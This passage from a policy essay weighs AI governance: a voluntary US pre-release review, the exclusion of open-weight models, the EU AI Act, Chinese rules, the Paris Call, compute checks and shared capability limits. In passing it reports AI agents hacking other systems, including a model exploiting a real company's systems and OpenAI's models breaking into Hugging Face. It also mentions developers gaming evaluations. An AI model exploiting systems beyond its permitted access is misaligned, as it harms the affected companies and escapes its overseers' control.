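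Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In practice, companies may feel less free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and developers know the same could happen to them if they decline a review.

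Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called secret, voluntary rules "baffling". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI publicly instead.

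They could all be partly right. Officials have good reason to keep their hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. There seems to be much less reason to hide who the trusted partners are. Early access to a model like Mythos is valuable, and Anthropic's choice of partners had already led to months of lobbying.

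### Does it make sense to leave out open models?

The framework excludes open models, and Axios reports that nothing in it restricts them after release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests the aim was probably to keep the United States competitive with China. Trump had said the week before that he didn't want restrictions under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China".

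The measured lag gives the exclusion some support. If downloadable models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, officials will usually have seen a new ability in a closed model well before anyone can download it. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Mythos Preview. If the review had existed in April, with the full 30 days, officials could have known about that level of ability 173 days before it became downloadable.

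Even when people know that an ability exists, they may not know which downloadable models have it. The US government already tests open-weight models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. By then a bad result can prompt a warning, but the model can't be recalled, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models.

Z.ai probably wouldn't have joined a voluntary American review anyway, since a Chinese company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. The exclusion matters more for American developers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan reports that the earlier Muse Spark 1.1 had found and exploited a flaw in a real company's systems during a hacking test, after a contractor accidentally left the model connected to the internet. If an American company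 publishes the weights of a model at or near the frontier, the government may not get months of warning from closed models first.

How close an open model has come to the state of the art also depends on the measure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index of useful tasks, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure it was nearly state of the art, although it was still well behind at writing attacks. The framework does not clearly define the term, so even without the exclusion, officials might struggle to say whether GLM-5.3 would have qualified.

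The exclusion partly benefits open developers, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and some aren't sure whether they may submit a model. Letting them volunteer for the same review would be an easy improvement. It wouldn't commit the government to blocking releases, and a developer that found a serious problem could still delay releasing the weights.

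### Europe, China and the Paris Call

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law of the three because it imposes binding duties and applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the models pose "systemic risk".

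Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Open-weight models at this level are not exempt, and no clause in the Act excuses a provider because its rivals are careless. The code of practice that explains how to comply allows some comparisons between models. METR (2025), a research non-profit, wrote a sample framework based on the code that includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". A provider can use this kind of comparison to show that its model is about as safe as an acceptable one, whereas the US companies' clauses let them point to a dangerous one.

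The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. GLM-5.3 may be close to that line. It uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token. If its base model learned from 27 trillion tokens, as GLM-5's did, the total is about 6.5 × 10²⁴:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

That is about a third below the threshold. Later training also counts and may have pushed GLM-5.3 over the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. But a fixed amount of computing is a poor proxy for hacking ability, since Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score without training a new base model.

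Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Z.ai had $106 million in revenue in 2025, and 3% of that is about $3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. A fine that size would be serious for the company, if the EU could collect it. However, the first cases may involve closed models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems.

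China regulates AI mainly as a public service. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China are responsible for what their models produce. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms with the authorities. These rules give the government a good deal of control over public chatbots in mainland China, but they don't apply to someone in Brazil who runs a Chinese model on a rented server.

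China doesn't seem to require developers to test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights. If it did, there would probably have been earlier delays, but Gabriel Wagner believes Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly delay an open release for safety. So a lot depends on the judgement of companies like Z.ai and Moonshot, which chose different precautions within a few months of each other.

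International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it doesn't oblige anyone to hold back a dangerous model. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared alerts could still help with jailbreaks and stolen accounts, which often affect several companies.

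### Should governments restrict dangerous open-weight releases?

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to its launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's own closed models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, which weakened his warning as an argument for trusting closed developers. The break-in didn't refute his concern about downloadable models, though, because OpenAI could at least stop its own agents.

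In an essay that month, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and urged Washington to support American open models as competition for Chinese ones, according to Fortune. OpenAI and Meta both have commercial reasons for their views, since OpenAI sells closed models and Meta was trying to catch up.

The United States could ban Meta from publishing dangerous open weights, but it couldn't stop Z.ai. American companies that wanted an open model would then have even more reason to use a Chinese one, and attackers would still have GLM-5.3. A ban would be more useful if the American model were well ahead of every Chinese open model, because it would then delay open access to the more advanced capabilities. The case for restricting a particular release should therefore depend on what people can already download. The companies' relaxation clauses rest on the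 same reasoning and carry the same danger that small increases add up.

Delaying the release of weights is a milder option. The developer could first host the model on its own servers, earning money and letting defenders use it, and publish the weights later. At the invented repair rate of 15% a month used earlier, defenders could fix about 7% of the weaknesses in Z.ai's two weeks and about 38% in the 90 days that maintainers normally get.

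Here too, rivals might not wait. Moonshot could publish first and take the users Z.ai hoped to attract. If several open developers accepted the same delay, each would lose much less by waiting. That agreement would also be easier to negotiate than a permanent ban because everyone still gets to publish, so I would start there. The agreement needs a clear trigger, such as a score on a hacking test that someone outside the company runs, or developers will disagree about which models are dangerous enough to delay.

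### Checking who rents the computers

Someone who downloads a large model still needs a computer that can run it, and many people will rent one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing for AI. The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but doesn't seem to have finalized it.

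Checks on large purchases of computing power are better suited to catching a new developer than a hacker. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, whereas Epoch AI's attacks with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 per Firefox release. A threshold low enough to catch such attacks would also apply to a huge number of ordinary customers. The checks could still slow the spread of dangerous abilities by making export controls harder to evade. A chip seller or cloud company that knows its final customer is better able to catch intermediaries like the ones Moonshot allegedly used.

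Duties on companies that host open models would be more useful against misuse, because these companies can see the requests, while a company that rents out a bare server mostly sees that the machine is busy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require these hosts, along with developers and companies that build AI products, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would benefit if its cheaper competitors had to pay for more safeguards, but the proposal addresses a real gap, since no company hosting GLM-5.3 interrupted Epoch AI's work on Firefox.

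Although monitoring by hosts wouldn't stop a skilled group with its own hardware, it would catch some of the less careful attackers, who probably also gain the most from a free model.

Others want to limit who uses foreign models. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). This could protect a power company from a model with hidden faults, but it would do almost nothing about misuse, because the restrictions would not apply to criminals such as ransomware gangs. The chairs also want to build up American open models. That may be the only lasting way to reduce demand for Chinese ones, but it would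 put more capable models on the internet.

### An agreed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved.

OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the first shared safety check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't set the threshold or said how a developer would pass.

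To measure how close a model is to a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate for models of any size and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests do.

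Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

GLM-5.3 is good evidence for Kaplan's objection. Its gains in hacking came from later training, so a limit on the base model's perplexity wouldn't have caught them. OpenAI also plans to use other tests, which answers part of the objection, but it would then have to rely mainly on those tests to detect hacking ability.

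Getting enough developers to join is the harder problem. If only the leading American companies stopped at a limit, open-weight developers could probably reach the same level of hacking ability in four to seven months. It might take them somewhat longer, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. The leading companies would then have to choose between keeping the limit while others passed them and giving it up. An agreement among only those companies can gain time, as Anthropic's restriction on Mythos did, but a lasting one would have to include the Chinese developers.

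Anthropic's policy contains a limited version of the commitment such an agreement needs. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety, and to delay its own models until it can. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise has the same weakness, because a single such competitor without a strong safety case is enough to release Anthropic from it.
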